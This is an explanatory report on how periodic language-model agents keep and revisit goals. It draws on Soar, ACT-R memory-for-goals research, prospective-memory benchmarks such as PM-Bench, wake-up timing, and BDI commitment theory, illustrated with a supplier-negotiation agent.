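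Soar already had a partial remedy. When it opened a subtask, it recorded the higher-level facts that had led to it (the *support set*) and removed the subtask if any of them changed. But it never updated the set, so it missed changes to facts that the agent began to rely on later. Wray and Laird's method, *Dynamic Hierarchical Justification*, keeps the set up to date. Each time the agent stores a lasting result in a subtask, Soar traces the reasoning behind that result back to higher-level facts and adds them to the set. When any fact in the set changes, Soar deletes the subtask and everything below it. If the subtask is still needed, the agent opens it again and starts over.

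Suppose the supplier agent leaves large boxes out of its sum because of a message from the manager that the company will stop using them. The message was not a reason to start the sum, so it would not be in a fixed support set. If the manager later decided to keep the large boxes, the agent could finish with the wrong total. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification would add the message to the set when the agent first relied on it, and would delete the partial sum when the manager changed the decision. Likewise, it would delete the second goal, and the third along with it, when the supplier accepted $49,500.

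Deleting a whole subtask can throw away work that is still valid. Members of the Soar group tried a more selective method that withdrew only the affected results. In a flight simulator, an agent using this method took at least twice as long as the original agent, and its records kept growing, so they abandoned the method.

Deletion can also leave something half done in the outside world. Wray and Laird give the example of a cook who must take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove before leaving. Similarly, the supplier agent might have asked another firm to reserve stock, and somebody would have to cancel the reservation. Wray and Laird propose keeping anything the agent must remember or clean up in the top-level task, which has no higher level whose changes could delete it. If a sequence of actions must not stop partway, the agent can copy the relevant facts to the top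 level and work from the copies until it finishes. A periodic agent can keep such information in its task record, as long as it writes the entry before acting.

### How Dynamic Hierarchical Justification performed

Wray and Laird compared the new method with agents that other researchers had already built using fixed support sets. In the first test, an agent had to stack three blocks in order from each of 981 starting positions. In the second, a lead pilot and a "wing" pilot assigned to follow it flew ten-minute patrols in a reduced version of TacAir-Soar. Each version of each pilot flew 43 to 56 patrols. The table gives the old method's figure first, then the new method's.

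| | Stacking blocks | Lead pilot | Wing pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent | 188 → 175 | 591 → 539 | 591 → 539 |
| Average rule firings | 720 → 856 | 2,438 → 2,064 | 16,540 → 6,321 |
| Average computing time (milliseconds) | 413 → 392 | 1,683 → 1,030 | 12,576 → 2,175 |

The new agents needed fewer rules in both tests because the architecture now handled situations that programmers previously had to anticipate. In the block-stacking test, where nothing changes unexpectedly, the extra caution brought little benefit. The agent kept deleting and reopening subtasks, which raised the average number of decisions from 87 to 141. It still finished slightly sooner, but only because its new rules happened to be faster to match, and Wray and Laird do not expect that speedup in general.

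The pilots gained more, but only part of the gain came from removing stale subtasks. The new method forced programmers to move commands such as "turn to this heading" to the top level, where every subtask could access them. This stopped the wing pilot from issuing the same command twice, which accounts for much of its improvement. The new agents also took longer to fire a missile after an enemy came into range, averaging 0.95 seconds compared with 0.27 seconds for the old ones, though no more enemies escaped as a result.

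A smaller experiment tested stale subgoals more directly. As an agent was about to put a block on an empty part of the table, another block appeared there. The old agent failed because its programmer had assumed that blocks would not move by themselves. The new agent had no special knowledge about moving blocks either, but it dropped the outdated subtask and chose one that fitted the new situation. These tests support recording the reasons for a subgoal, but none of them restarted an agent from stored notes, so they don't show how well this would work for an agent woken at intervals.

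### How far the comparison with language agents goes

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) used Soar's memories and decision loop as a guide to organising agents built on language models. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten older architectures, mechanism by mechanism, with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 publications on more specialised systems.

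The comparison is closest for storage. Current frameworks can save an agent's state, pause it and resume it later, and some specialised systems learn from experience what to store and discard. The reason for having two kinds of memory is also similar. Laird explains that Soar keeps long-term knowledge out of working memory because matching rules takes more computation as working memory grows. A language model likewise needs more computation to process a longer context.

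The comparison is weaker for control, meaning what happens to a goal when something goes wrong or changes. Fan and Lan argue that a saved copy of an agent's state is not equivalent to a Soar substate unless the system also identifies the kind of impasse and confines the work on it to a separate state. They found parts of this mechanism in different systems. PALADIN matches types of tool error to recovery actions, Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch, and Reflexion uses feedback from failed attempts to change later behaviour. But no system they reviewed combined all of Soar's steps, from detecting the impasse to compiling its solution into a reusable rule. One person assigned the review's ratings, which Fan and Lan call provisional, and their search ended in July 2026, so a system they did not review may already do this.

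Agents also differ in how they store their goals. An ACT-R production tests whether a slot contains a particular value, so the same goal chunk matches the same productions every time. A language agent usually stores its plans as ordinary text, and Fan and Lan point out that the meaning of this text depends on a later model call. "Get a better price" might lead one run to offer a two-year commitment and the next to contact a competitor. This flexibility is often useful because a language model can respond sensibly to an email that no programmer anticipated. But a model also produces an answer when it lacks the knowledge to give a good one, whereas Soar registers an impasse whenever its rules fail to settle on an operator.

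A language model also doesn't automatically remove stale subgoals. In a continuous agent, the text of an abandoned subgoal stays in the context, where a later call may take it up again. A periodic agent can avoid this by storing only its main goal and the current facts. Each fresh start then clears every subgoal, and the agent reopens the ones that still seem necessary. This is a cruder version of Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, which removes subgoals selectively. The agent has to repeat some work, such as adding up the same seven invoices. An agent that saves its full stack avoids that work but needs some way to check the reasons for each subgoal.

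Fan and Lan propose giving part of this job to a separate controller. The language model would suggest actions and interpret events, while a lasting record outside the model would hold the goals, unresolved failures and remaining budget. The controller would decide which of the model's suggestions took effect. They have not yet tested the design. For the supplier agent, a few lines of ordinary code could check the latest quote at every wake-up and close the "lower price" subgoal once the quote was within the $50,000 limit. But if the agent had opened a subgoal because the sales contact seemed annoyed, judging whether that reason still held would take another model call.

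## Recovering a suspended goal and acting on it at the right time

Soar keeps suspended goals on a stack, while ACT-R has to retrieve them from memory. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people have no such stack and remember goals the way they remember other facts. Their theory describes what it takes to return to a goal after doing something else, which a periodic agent has to do at every wake-up. The agent must also act on the goal at the right moment, and waking on a timer can make it late.

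### Goals in ordinary memory

*Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 1999) collects evidence that human memory, unlike a stack, does not reliably return goals intact, in the right order or without effort. People set off on an errand and forget its purpose halfway. In arithmetic problems, they take up subgoals in orders that vary from person to person. They also leave the original in the photocopier after taking the copies, whereas a stack would keep the main goal until the whole job was done. Holding goals in mind takes effort too, and people whose strategies reduce that load do better on a standard reasoning test.

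In the 2002 model, every goal has an *activation*, a number for how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal controls behaviour. Activation rises each time a person retrieves the goal and falls as the goal gets older:

*m = ln(n / √T)*

Here *m* is the goal's activation, *n* is the number of times it has been retrieved and *T* is its age in tenths of a second. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone concentrating on a goal can retrieve it ten times a second, so after 1.5 seconds of concentration *n* and *T* are both 15, and the activation is ln(15/√15), or about 1.4. If the person then turns to other work without thinking of the goal again, its activation seven seconds after it was formed is ln(15/√70), or about 0.6. At 22.5 seconds it reaches zero, the threshold below which, in the model, a person cannot retrieve a goal without help.

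Older goals fade in the same way, so some are still active when a new one arrives. The *interference level* is the expected activation of the most active old goal. A new goal must be more active than this to control behaviour, and even then random fluctuations sometimes make an old goal more active.

Under the *strengthening constraint*, a person must spend time on a new goal to raise it above the interference level. But strengthening a goal also makes it interfere more with the next one. Altmann and Trafton's formula gives an interference level of ln(*n*/√70) + 0.12 for a puzzle in which a new goal arises about every seven seconds and every goal is retrieved *n* times.

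| Time spent on each goal | Activation of the new goal | Interference level | Age at which activation reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.4 | 0.7 | 22.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.7 | 1.4 | 90 seconds |

With half a second, the new goal has a clear lead over competing goals but fades long before the next one is due. With three seconds, it lasts, but its lead is only 0.3 and competing goals displace it more often. Altmann and Trafton concluded that one to two seconds is about right. People solving the puzzle took 2.4 seconds per goal when planning, including the time to work out the next subgoal.

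Under the *priming constraint*, a suspended goal needs a cue to become more active than the newer goals that have displaced it. The cue is something in the person's surroundings or thoughts that raises the goal's activation. The person must have attended to the cue and the goal together before the interruption, and must come across the cue again afterwards. A good cue also has few links to other goals. When a phone rings, the seconds before answering it therefore give the person time to link the unfinished task to something that will still be there after the call.

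### The Tower of Hanoi test

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a tower of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first has to move the one above it, and so on up the tower, which creates a chain of subgoals. In the simulation, each disk is the cue for its own goal. A move usually uncovers the disk that has to move next, and seeing that disk helps the model retrieve where it should go.

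The simulation was first fitted to how long people in an earlier experiment took over each move. It accounted for 99% of the variation in those times for four-disk puzzles and 95% for five-disk puzzles. With goal retrieval disabled, the five-disk figure fell to 52%. However, an older simulation with a goal stack had fitted the times equally well, so the times alone cannot show which theory is right.

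The players' errors are more informative. A stack never loses a goal, so the older simulation solved every puzzle in the fewest possible moves. Altmann and Trafton left their own simulation unchanged and used it to predict how many moves people would need. For four disks, where the minimum is 15 moves, it predicted 17.7 on average, and people needed 19.2. For five disks, where the minimum is 31, it predicted 50.6, and people needed 53.5. These results count against the idea that people store goals in a perfect stack, at least for this puzzle, though Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that the players used the disks as cues.

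### What interruptions cost people

Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, measured the delay in returning to a goal after an interruption, using a related puzzle with disks of equal size. In their first experiment, 20 students planned six-move solutions, and the computer sometimes interrupted them after the third move with short questions about their mood. The fourth move took 2.7 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a six-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one. The students solved the puzzles about as accurately in every condition.

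In a later experiment, 27 students worked from memory, without a picture of the target arrangement. Every interruption lasted nine seconds. The next move took 2.0 seconds without an interruption, 2.8 after a blank screen, 5.2 after a series of easy sums and 6.8 after a single hard sum.

The effect of length fits the activation equation, because a goal that waits longer fades further. The effect of difficulty is harder to explain. If each sum had added a competing goal, the easy condition, with up to four sums, should have done more harm than the hard condition, with only one. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that hard work during an interruption may leave less activation to support the suspended goal, but the model would have to be developed further to explain this. In another of their experiments, sums given between two puzzles, when the students had no unfinished goal to remember, did not reliably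 slow them down.

### The three constraints in a periodic agent

Each constraint has a counterpart in the notes of a periodic agent. This is only an analogy, because the activation equation describes human memory and its numbers do not apply to a language model.

Old notes can lead an agent to act on an outdated version of its goal. Suppose the purchasing manager set the supplier agent a limit of $45,000, then raised it to $48,000 and finally to $50,000. If all three figures are in the notes, the model may use the wrong one. In experiments reported in *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of updates to the same item and had to give the latest value. With few updates, most errors were values from just before the last one. With more updates, the models increasingly gave much older values, and eventually some that had never been in the list. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026),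 instructing a model to ignore the earlier values helps only marginally. It is safer to keep replaced values out of the context and store them in an archive if they are still needed. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) proposes a similar treatment for settled commitments, in which the memory system stops favouring them in searches but does not delete them.

The agent also has to record a goal clearly enough that it will act on that goal over competing ones. A person strengthens a goal by repeating it, but an agent has to rely on the goal's wording and position in the record. "Annual limit: $50,000, replaces all earlier limits" at the top of the task record should work better than "manager seems fine with 50" in the middle of a long log. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models do worse with vague wording. It gave them conversations in which a user mentions a fact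 early on, such as having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and later writes something that calls for a warning, such as "I've arrived." The models did substantially worse when the early message only implied what they would have to watch for.

Finally, a cue must be present at wake-up. A harness that loads the task record before the first model call always meets this condition. An agent that has to search its memory may not, because it needs a reason to search and the right search terms. For example, the cue "I've arrived" has no words in common with a note about a cello. GPT-4.1 responded correctly in 60% of Zhang and colleagues' cases with the whole conversation in its context, but in only 52% when a search tool selected the most similar passages. With a memory system that always kept a few important facts in its context, it reached 62%. Search also gets harder as the memory grows. *The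 Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) used the same conversations and found that, in cases that depended on time, the relevant note was the closest match to the cue in 37% of the short versions and 1% of the long ones.

The analogy fails in at least two ways. Written notes do not fade, so a longer gap does harm only if the world has changed in the meantime. Interference also works differently. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted memory for new information more than the reverse, which is the opposite of the usual result in people. An agent with several versions of an assignment in its context may therefore be especially likely to follow an early one. It would probably give no warning, since more than 97% of the wrong answers in that study carried no sign of uncertainty.

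### Remembering to do something later

*Prospective memory* is remembering to do something at a later time or when a certain event occurs, such as buying bread on the way home. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) describes five stages of this process, which Ellis proposed in 1996. The supplier agent would have to go through the same stages if the manager wrote, "If they offer a discount for early payment, ask me first." It would have to record the instruction (encoding), keep it through many wake-ups (retention), recognise the right email when it comes (initiation), ask the manager (execution), and mark the instruction as done so that it does not ask again (completion).

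Initiation is the difficult stage to explain because someone who doesn't have the intention in mind has no obvious reason to try to retrieve it. In Trafton and Harrison's ACT-R model, retrieval happens as a by-product of reading. The model looks for memories related to each word it reads, and sometimes it retrieves the intention. When it does, it checks that the cue is present, acts, and then retrieves the task it was doing before.

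Trafton and Harrison compared the model with a 1990 experiment by Einstein and McDaniel, in which 48 people memorised lists of words and had to press a key whenever a particular word appeared. Young adults remembered to press it 28% of the time when the word was "rake" and 83% of the time when it was the unfamiliar "sone". In the model, this difference comes from the number of other memories linked to the cue. The strength of each link is 3.1 minus the natural logarithm of that number, so it is 3.1 when the cue has one link and only 0.4 when it has 15. The model matched the results closely, but this was an easier test than Altmann and Trafton's prediction of errors, because Trafton and Harrison had fitted three settings to the same data. Each participant also saw the target word only three times.

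The finding suggests how to write reminders for agents, although nobody has shown that the same formula works for them. If a supplier writes every day about deliveries, "when an email mentions early payment" is a better cue than "when the supplier writes" because it is more specific and easier to act on correctly.

Language models can recall a fact when asked and still fail to act on it unprompted. When Zhang and colleagues asked leading models directly about facts in their conversations, the models answered correctly about 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. But the models acted on the same facts unprompted much less often as the context grew. Adding an unrelated request to the message that contained the trigger also reduced how often GPT-4.1 gave the necessary warning, from 73% of cases to 37%.

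Models can also act when they should not. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave the warning in 98% of the simple cases that needed one, but it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time when the user had already dealt with the problem. GPT-4o gave only 63% of the needed warnings but correctly stayed silent 83% of the time.

### PM-Bench: a simulated week of delayed tasks

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) is a broader test that puts an agent through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities. It also decides whether to carry out any delayed tasks from a menu that includes decoys. Some tasks have a set time, such as sending an email at 11:50, and others depend on an event, such as a form appearing on an appointment portal. The agent cannot see the clock,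 its email or nine other sources of information unless it checks them. Seven tasks carry over to a later day, and 11 updates cancel, move or change a task.

The main score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions that were not due (false alarms). It is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts correct actions, *FP* false alarms and *FN* due tasks that the agent did not select at that step. If three tasks are due and the agent carries out two of them plus one that is not due, its F1 is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 67%.

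Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4, in eight setups. One was a plain agent, and another kept a to-do list that it updated at every step. Three setups used heartbeats, which here are regular reminders to consider checking the hidden sources. In one of these, the agent decided whether to switch the reminders on, and in the other two they came automatically every 60 or 30 simulated minutes. The last three setups used a team of three specialist agents. In one, a coordinator made the final choice, and the other two replayed the same evidence and let the specialists vote.

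| Setup | Mean F1 | False alarms, all models | Cross-day tasks done on time | Changed tasks done on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Automatic, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Automatic, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Team with coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |
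| Team, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 17.9% | 38.9% |
| Team, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 16.1% | 23.6% |

The optional heartbeat has the highest average, but most of its lead comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.0% as a plain agent and 71.9% with the heartbeat. Without that model, the averages are 62.6% for the plain agent, 64.1% for the optional heartbeat and 65.0% for the to-do list. The best setup also varied among the strongest models. GPT-5.4 did best with the optional heartbeat, at 79.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best as a plain agent, at 78.9%.

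Automatic reminders helped with tasks that required checking the clock. With a reminder every 30 minutes, agents completed 60% of these tasks on time, compared with 46% for the plain agent. But agents with reminders had more than twice as many false alarms, which outweighed the gain. Checking more often does little good if an agent cannot judge which tasks are due. The team with a coordinator checked the hidden sources 1,661 times, compared with 106 for the plain agents, but still scored much lower.

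No setup completed more than half of the cross-day tasks on time. The differences between setups are less certain, because seven tasks and eight models give only 56 attempts per setup. The optional-heartbeat setup succeeded in 28 attempts and the plain agent in 25.

These heartbeats are reminders inside a simulation. The run continues and the agent keeps its context instead of rebuilding its state from notes, so PM-Bench does not compare periodic agents with continuous ones. It does suggest that periodic agents might also act too readily, since they are prompted to look for work at every wake-up. OpenClaw's heartbeat makes it easy for the agent to do nothing. When nothing needs attention, the agent can answer with a fixed code, and the harness then sends no message to the user (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026).

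### Keeping a list of pending intentions

Later work raised scores on the same test by changing the model's external memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate list of things still to do. Each entry contains the objective, the condition for acting, whether the task is one-time or recurring, and links to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model decides whether to act, look for a missing fact or wait. The system removes one-time entries after the agent acts on them, and any entries the user withdraws.

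With this list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 52% to 76% on PM-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 46% to 73%, and GPT-4o from 48% to 70%. False alarms also fell, in Haiku's case from 58 per 100 steps to about 8. In one example, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, and the user later cancelled the call. Two other memory systems found notes about the call and proposed it too early, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. The new system waited and then dropped the task when the user cancelled.

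The comparison slightly favours the new system because both Claude models also received lessons drawn from the test's scoring after each simulated day, which an agent would rarely get in ordinary use. GPT-4o got no feedback of this kind on PM-Bench and still gained 22 points, so the list itself probably accounts for much of the improvement. Bei and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the links to supporting messages, Haiku's score fell by 8 points and its false alarms more than doubled. When the system stopped removing completed tasks, false alarms rose for both Claude models.

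A list like this suits a periodic agent well because it is short and the harness can load it at every wake-up. But Bei and colleagues did not test fresh runs either. Neither study included any of the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current agents may well score higher.

### What a timer costs

Even an agent with a perfect list can act only when it is awake. Suppose an agent wakes every *L* minutes and deals with events as soon as it wakes, and an event is equally likely to happen at any moment between wake-ups. The mean delay is then *L*/2 minutes. The chance of catching an opportunity that lasts *w* minutes is *w*/*L*, or 1 if *w* is at least *L*. The supplier agent wakes every 30 minutes, so its mean delay is 15 minutes and it catches a third of 10-minute opportunities on average.

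| Interval | Wake-ups per day | Mean delay | Chance of catching a 10-minute opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 288 | 2.5 minutes | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 7.5 minutes | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 33% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 17% |
| 1 day | 1 | 12 hours | 0.7% |

If the agent also needs three minutes to read the offer and reply, it has to wake at least three minutes before the offer expires. At a 30-minute interval, this lowers its chance of replying in time from 33% to 23%.

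An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule can miss a recurring opportunity every time. If the supplier releases discounted stock from 10:05 to 10:15 every morning, an agent that wakes on the hour and half-hour will always miss it. Shifting each wake-up by a random few minutes would give the agent a chance, and an alarm set for 10:05 would wake it in time every day.

For many goals these delays hardly matter. If the contract takes ten rounds of email, waiting for the timer adds two and a half hours to a job with a three-week deadline. But an agent that buys at auction could miss most of its purchases if it woke at the same interval. Both agents still have their goals, so a late action alone is not evidence of weak goal persistence.

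### Timers and event triggers

An *event trigger* starts a run when something happens, such as the arrival of an email. This removes most of the delay and avoids runs with nothing to do. The trigger is often a program that uses little compute and checks for events at short intervals. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which agents work on open-ended research problems, a manager program checks a folder for new results every five seconds. When a result warrants reflection, the program interrupts the agent, saves its session and resumes it with the result and new instructions. A continuous agent can also need such interruptions, because it cannot read an email while waiting for a long computation to finish.

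The harness must judge whether some events justify waking the agent, since most emails do not affect the contract. A program smaller than a language model may be enough for this. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) compared nine kinds of trigger. A small model trained on sequences of events ranked events most accurately and took about 11 milliseconds per event, while the triggers based on language models took between 40 milliseconds and almost four seconds. However, a filter that wrongly discards an email could delay the agent far longer than a 30-minute timer would.

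Event triggers also cannot respond when an expected event doesn't happen. If the supplier never answers, no email arrives to wake the agent, and the contract could run out while it waits. A timer would wake the agent anyway. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) makes a similar argument for regular heartbeats, which let an agent reflect and plan even when no outside task arrives. For known dates, a one-time alarm is better than an event trigger or a regular heartbeat. OpenClaw has separate scheduled jobs for this, alongside its 30-minute heartbeat.

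The supplier agent could therefore wake for each email from the supplier or the manager, once a day to check for silence, and once at a fixed time before the contract expires. If it received 12 emails in three weeks, it would wake 34 times instead of 1,008. It would also have fewer chances to damage its notes. If each rewrite of the goal again had a 99% chance of preserving it, the goal would have a 71% chance of lasting the three weeks, instead of almost none.

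Like subgoals, stored triggers can go stale. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may no longer have permission for an action it scheduled last week. When its final alarm goes off, the supplier agent should therefore check the current task record before acting.

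## Commitment, and whether each wake-up reopens the decision

An agent that reads its task record at every wake-up learns its goal, but it must still decide whether to continue with its existing plan or reconsider it. Reconsidering too often wastes effort and leads the agent to abandon half-finished work, while reconsidering too rarely keeps it following plans that no longer make sense. Philosophers and computer scientists studied this problem, which they called *commitment*, decades before anyone built agents from language models.

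### An intention settles a question

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. The purchasing manager can want both the cheapest packaging and the most reliable supplier without choosing between them. Once the manager intends to renew the current contract, the choice of supplier is settled, and the manager does not reopen it without a reason.

Rao and Georgeff (2013) explain in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* that, in Bratman's account, an intention guides later thinking in two ways. It raises new problems, such as how to get the price down, and it rules out options that conflict with it, such as signing with another firm. Both effects save time. An agent with unlimited time could compare all its options afresh at every moment, but the world changes while a real agent thinks, and it might still be comparing suppliers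 when the contract ran out. Bratman therefore wanted a balance between keeping intentions and reconsidering them.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque made part of this theory precise in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which spells out when an agent can drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate its definition of a *persistent goal*. For an agent *x* and a condition *p* that it wants to bring about, P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) holds when all three of these hold:

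CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)

BEL(*x*, ¬*p*)

BEFORE( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) )

CHOOSE stands for what the agent has chosen as a goal and BEL for what it believes. LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will become true, and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. BEFORE(*A*, *B*) means that if *B* ever happens, *A* happens first. So the supplier agent has chosen to get the contract renewed and believes that it hasn't been renewed yet. Before it gives up the goal, it must come to believe either that it has succeeded or that it never will.

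A periodic agent that loses its notes breaks this rule, because it stops pursuing the renewal without having formed either belief. The rule also doesn't let an agent stop when its manager cancels the job. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that follows the rule fanatically committed. They contrast this with Cohen and Levesque's *relativized* commitment, which an agent may also drop when it believes that some other specified condition holds. An agent that works for somebody else needs relativized commitment, with the manager's cancellation as the extra condition.

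Singh raised three objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory in 1992, and Creel and colleagues try to answer them. One is that the theory implies an agent can achieve its goals without acting. The theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever, so an agent that never comes to think its goal impossible must eventually believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs about the goal are always right, it has succeeded, whether or not it has acted. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever.

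Singh also pointed out that an agent in this theory cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Intending an action means having the goal of having done it, and an agent cannot have that goal if it believes it has just done the action. Creel and colleagues answer that an agent intends an action for the sake of an outcome. A lumberjack makes the second stroke to deepen the cut left by the first. It also helps to write notes in terms of outcomes. After one reminder has gone out, "send a reminder" is ambiguous, but "get an answer by Friday" is still clear.

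The third objection is that an agent with two intentions would have to know in advance how it will interleave all their steps. Creel and colleagues reply by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. An agent with a weak intention is committed to bringing something about but may not have a complete plan. An agent with a strong intention also believes that a particular sequence of actions is about to succeed. A periodic agent would carry mostly weak intentions from one wake-up to the next, since it rarely knows how the supplier will reply.

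### The belief-desire-intention loop

*Belief-desire-intention* agents, or BDI agents, put Bratman's ideas into a program. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the control loop. The agent starts with some beliefs, some intentions and an empty plan, and then repeats four steps:

1. It observes the world and updates its beliefs.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions.
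3. If it does reconsider, it lists its options, chooses which to intend, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. If the plan is not empty, it carries out the next action and removes it from the plan.

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper defines three forms of commitment for such agents, which differ in when the agent may give up an intention.

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | If the supplier closes down | If the manager cancels |
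|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Stops | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops in both cases because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. In symbols, single-minded commitment is:

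INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U ( BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*) ) )

Here ◇*p* means that *p* eventually becomes true, "inevitable" means on every possible future, "optional" means on at least one, and U means "until". The last part is looser than Cohen and Levesque's condition, because a single-minded agent can give up if it merely lacks the belief that success is possible, whereas their agent must believe that success is impossible. If a periodic agent's notes omit that the supplier is still willing to talk, the agent could drop its goal out of ignorance and still count as single-minded.

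The paper also proves that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal if it performs only intended actions and still believes after each one that the goal is achievable. Rao and Georgeff consider the second condition reasonable in a world without surprises, since the agent would not forget its earlier beliefs. A periodic agent meets that condition only if its notes preserve the belief.

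### Bold and cautious agents

None of these definitions specifies how often an agent should reconsider. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied that question by simulation in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They used a simplified version of *Tileworld*, a grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A *bold* agent reconsiders only after finishing its current plan, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. The simulations showed that commitment can make an agent more effective, and later researchers repeated and extended them.

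Pollack used a richer Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. A committed agent ignored new options that conflicted with its plan unless they looked important enough to trigger an override set in advance. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

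More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent beat the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. As the world changed faster, the benefit of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the pace rises, time spent thinking lowers the score more, so reducing it through commitment helps more. But in a very fast world the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity lowers its score more. Beyond a certain point, more commitment made no difference.

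Schut and Wooldridge also varied how long planning took, from zero to one, two or four steps per plan. Their agent moved around a grid 20 squares wide and earned points by reaching holes. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They measured the rate of change by the number of steps the world took for each step of the agent, from 1 to 80, and scored each agent by the share of the available points it collected.

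When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent did better once the world's rate of change passed about 28. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps. If those are the world's steps, a hole at that rate lasted for about 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, roughly the time it takes to cross the grid. So the cautious agent did better when many holes were disappearing before an agent could reach them. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it planned again after every move.

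In Pollack's experiments, commitment never did harm on average, even in the fastest-changing worlds. In Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld, the cautious agent had an advantage when planning took no time. The two results are compatible because thinking did take time in Pollack's Tileworld.

### Choosing when to reconsider

A designer often cannot know in advance how fast an agent's surroundings will change. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent that treats reconsidering as one more action whose benefits and drawbacks it weighs. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its intentions. Theirs estimates when that is by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last reconsidered. It carries on if its target is closer than the result, and reconsiders if the target is farther away.

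Suppose the average distance is eight squares. If one new hole has probably appeared, the agent keeps heading for any target up to eight squares away. If four probably have, it reconsiders unless its target is within two squares. Its commitment therefore grows as it gets closer to finishing and weakens as its surroundings change more.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored higher than both fixed types at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score came close to the bold agent's, with far fewer moves. Its commitment also fell, and Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while a slow planner is still working. The experimenters told the agent how quickly holes appeared and disappeared, which few real agents would know.

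The supplier agent's world changes slowly. If it receives 12 emails in three weeks and wakes 1,008 times, at most about 1% of its wake-ups bring news by email. Weighing all its options at the other 99% would rarely improve the plan. It would do better to keep to its plan between emails and reconsider when one arrives, or when a deadline passes without one.

### What a wake-up reopens

A periodic agent starts the BDI loop from the beginning at every wake-up. If its notes contain its intentions and its plan, the harness can load both, and the agent carries on as if the loop had never stopped. If they contain only the goal, the agent has no plan to carry out, so it has to list its options and choose again, as a cautious agent does, even if it wasn't designed to be one.

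Suppose the supplier agent's notes contain only "Renew the packaging contract for at most $50,000. Supplier wants $51,500." The agent might offer a two-year commitment in one run, ask a competitor for a quote in the next, and ask the manager for more money in a third. Each move is sensible by itself, but together they would confuse the supplier and waste the manager's time. This could happen even without new information, because language models generate text partly at random.

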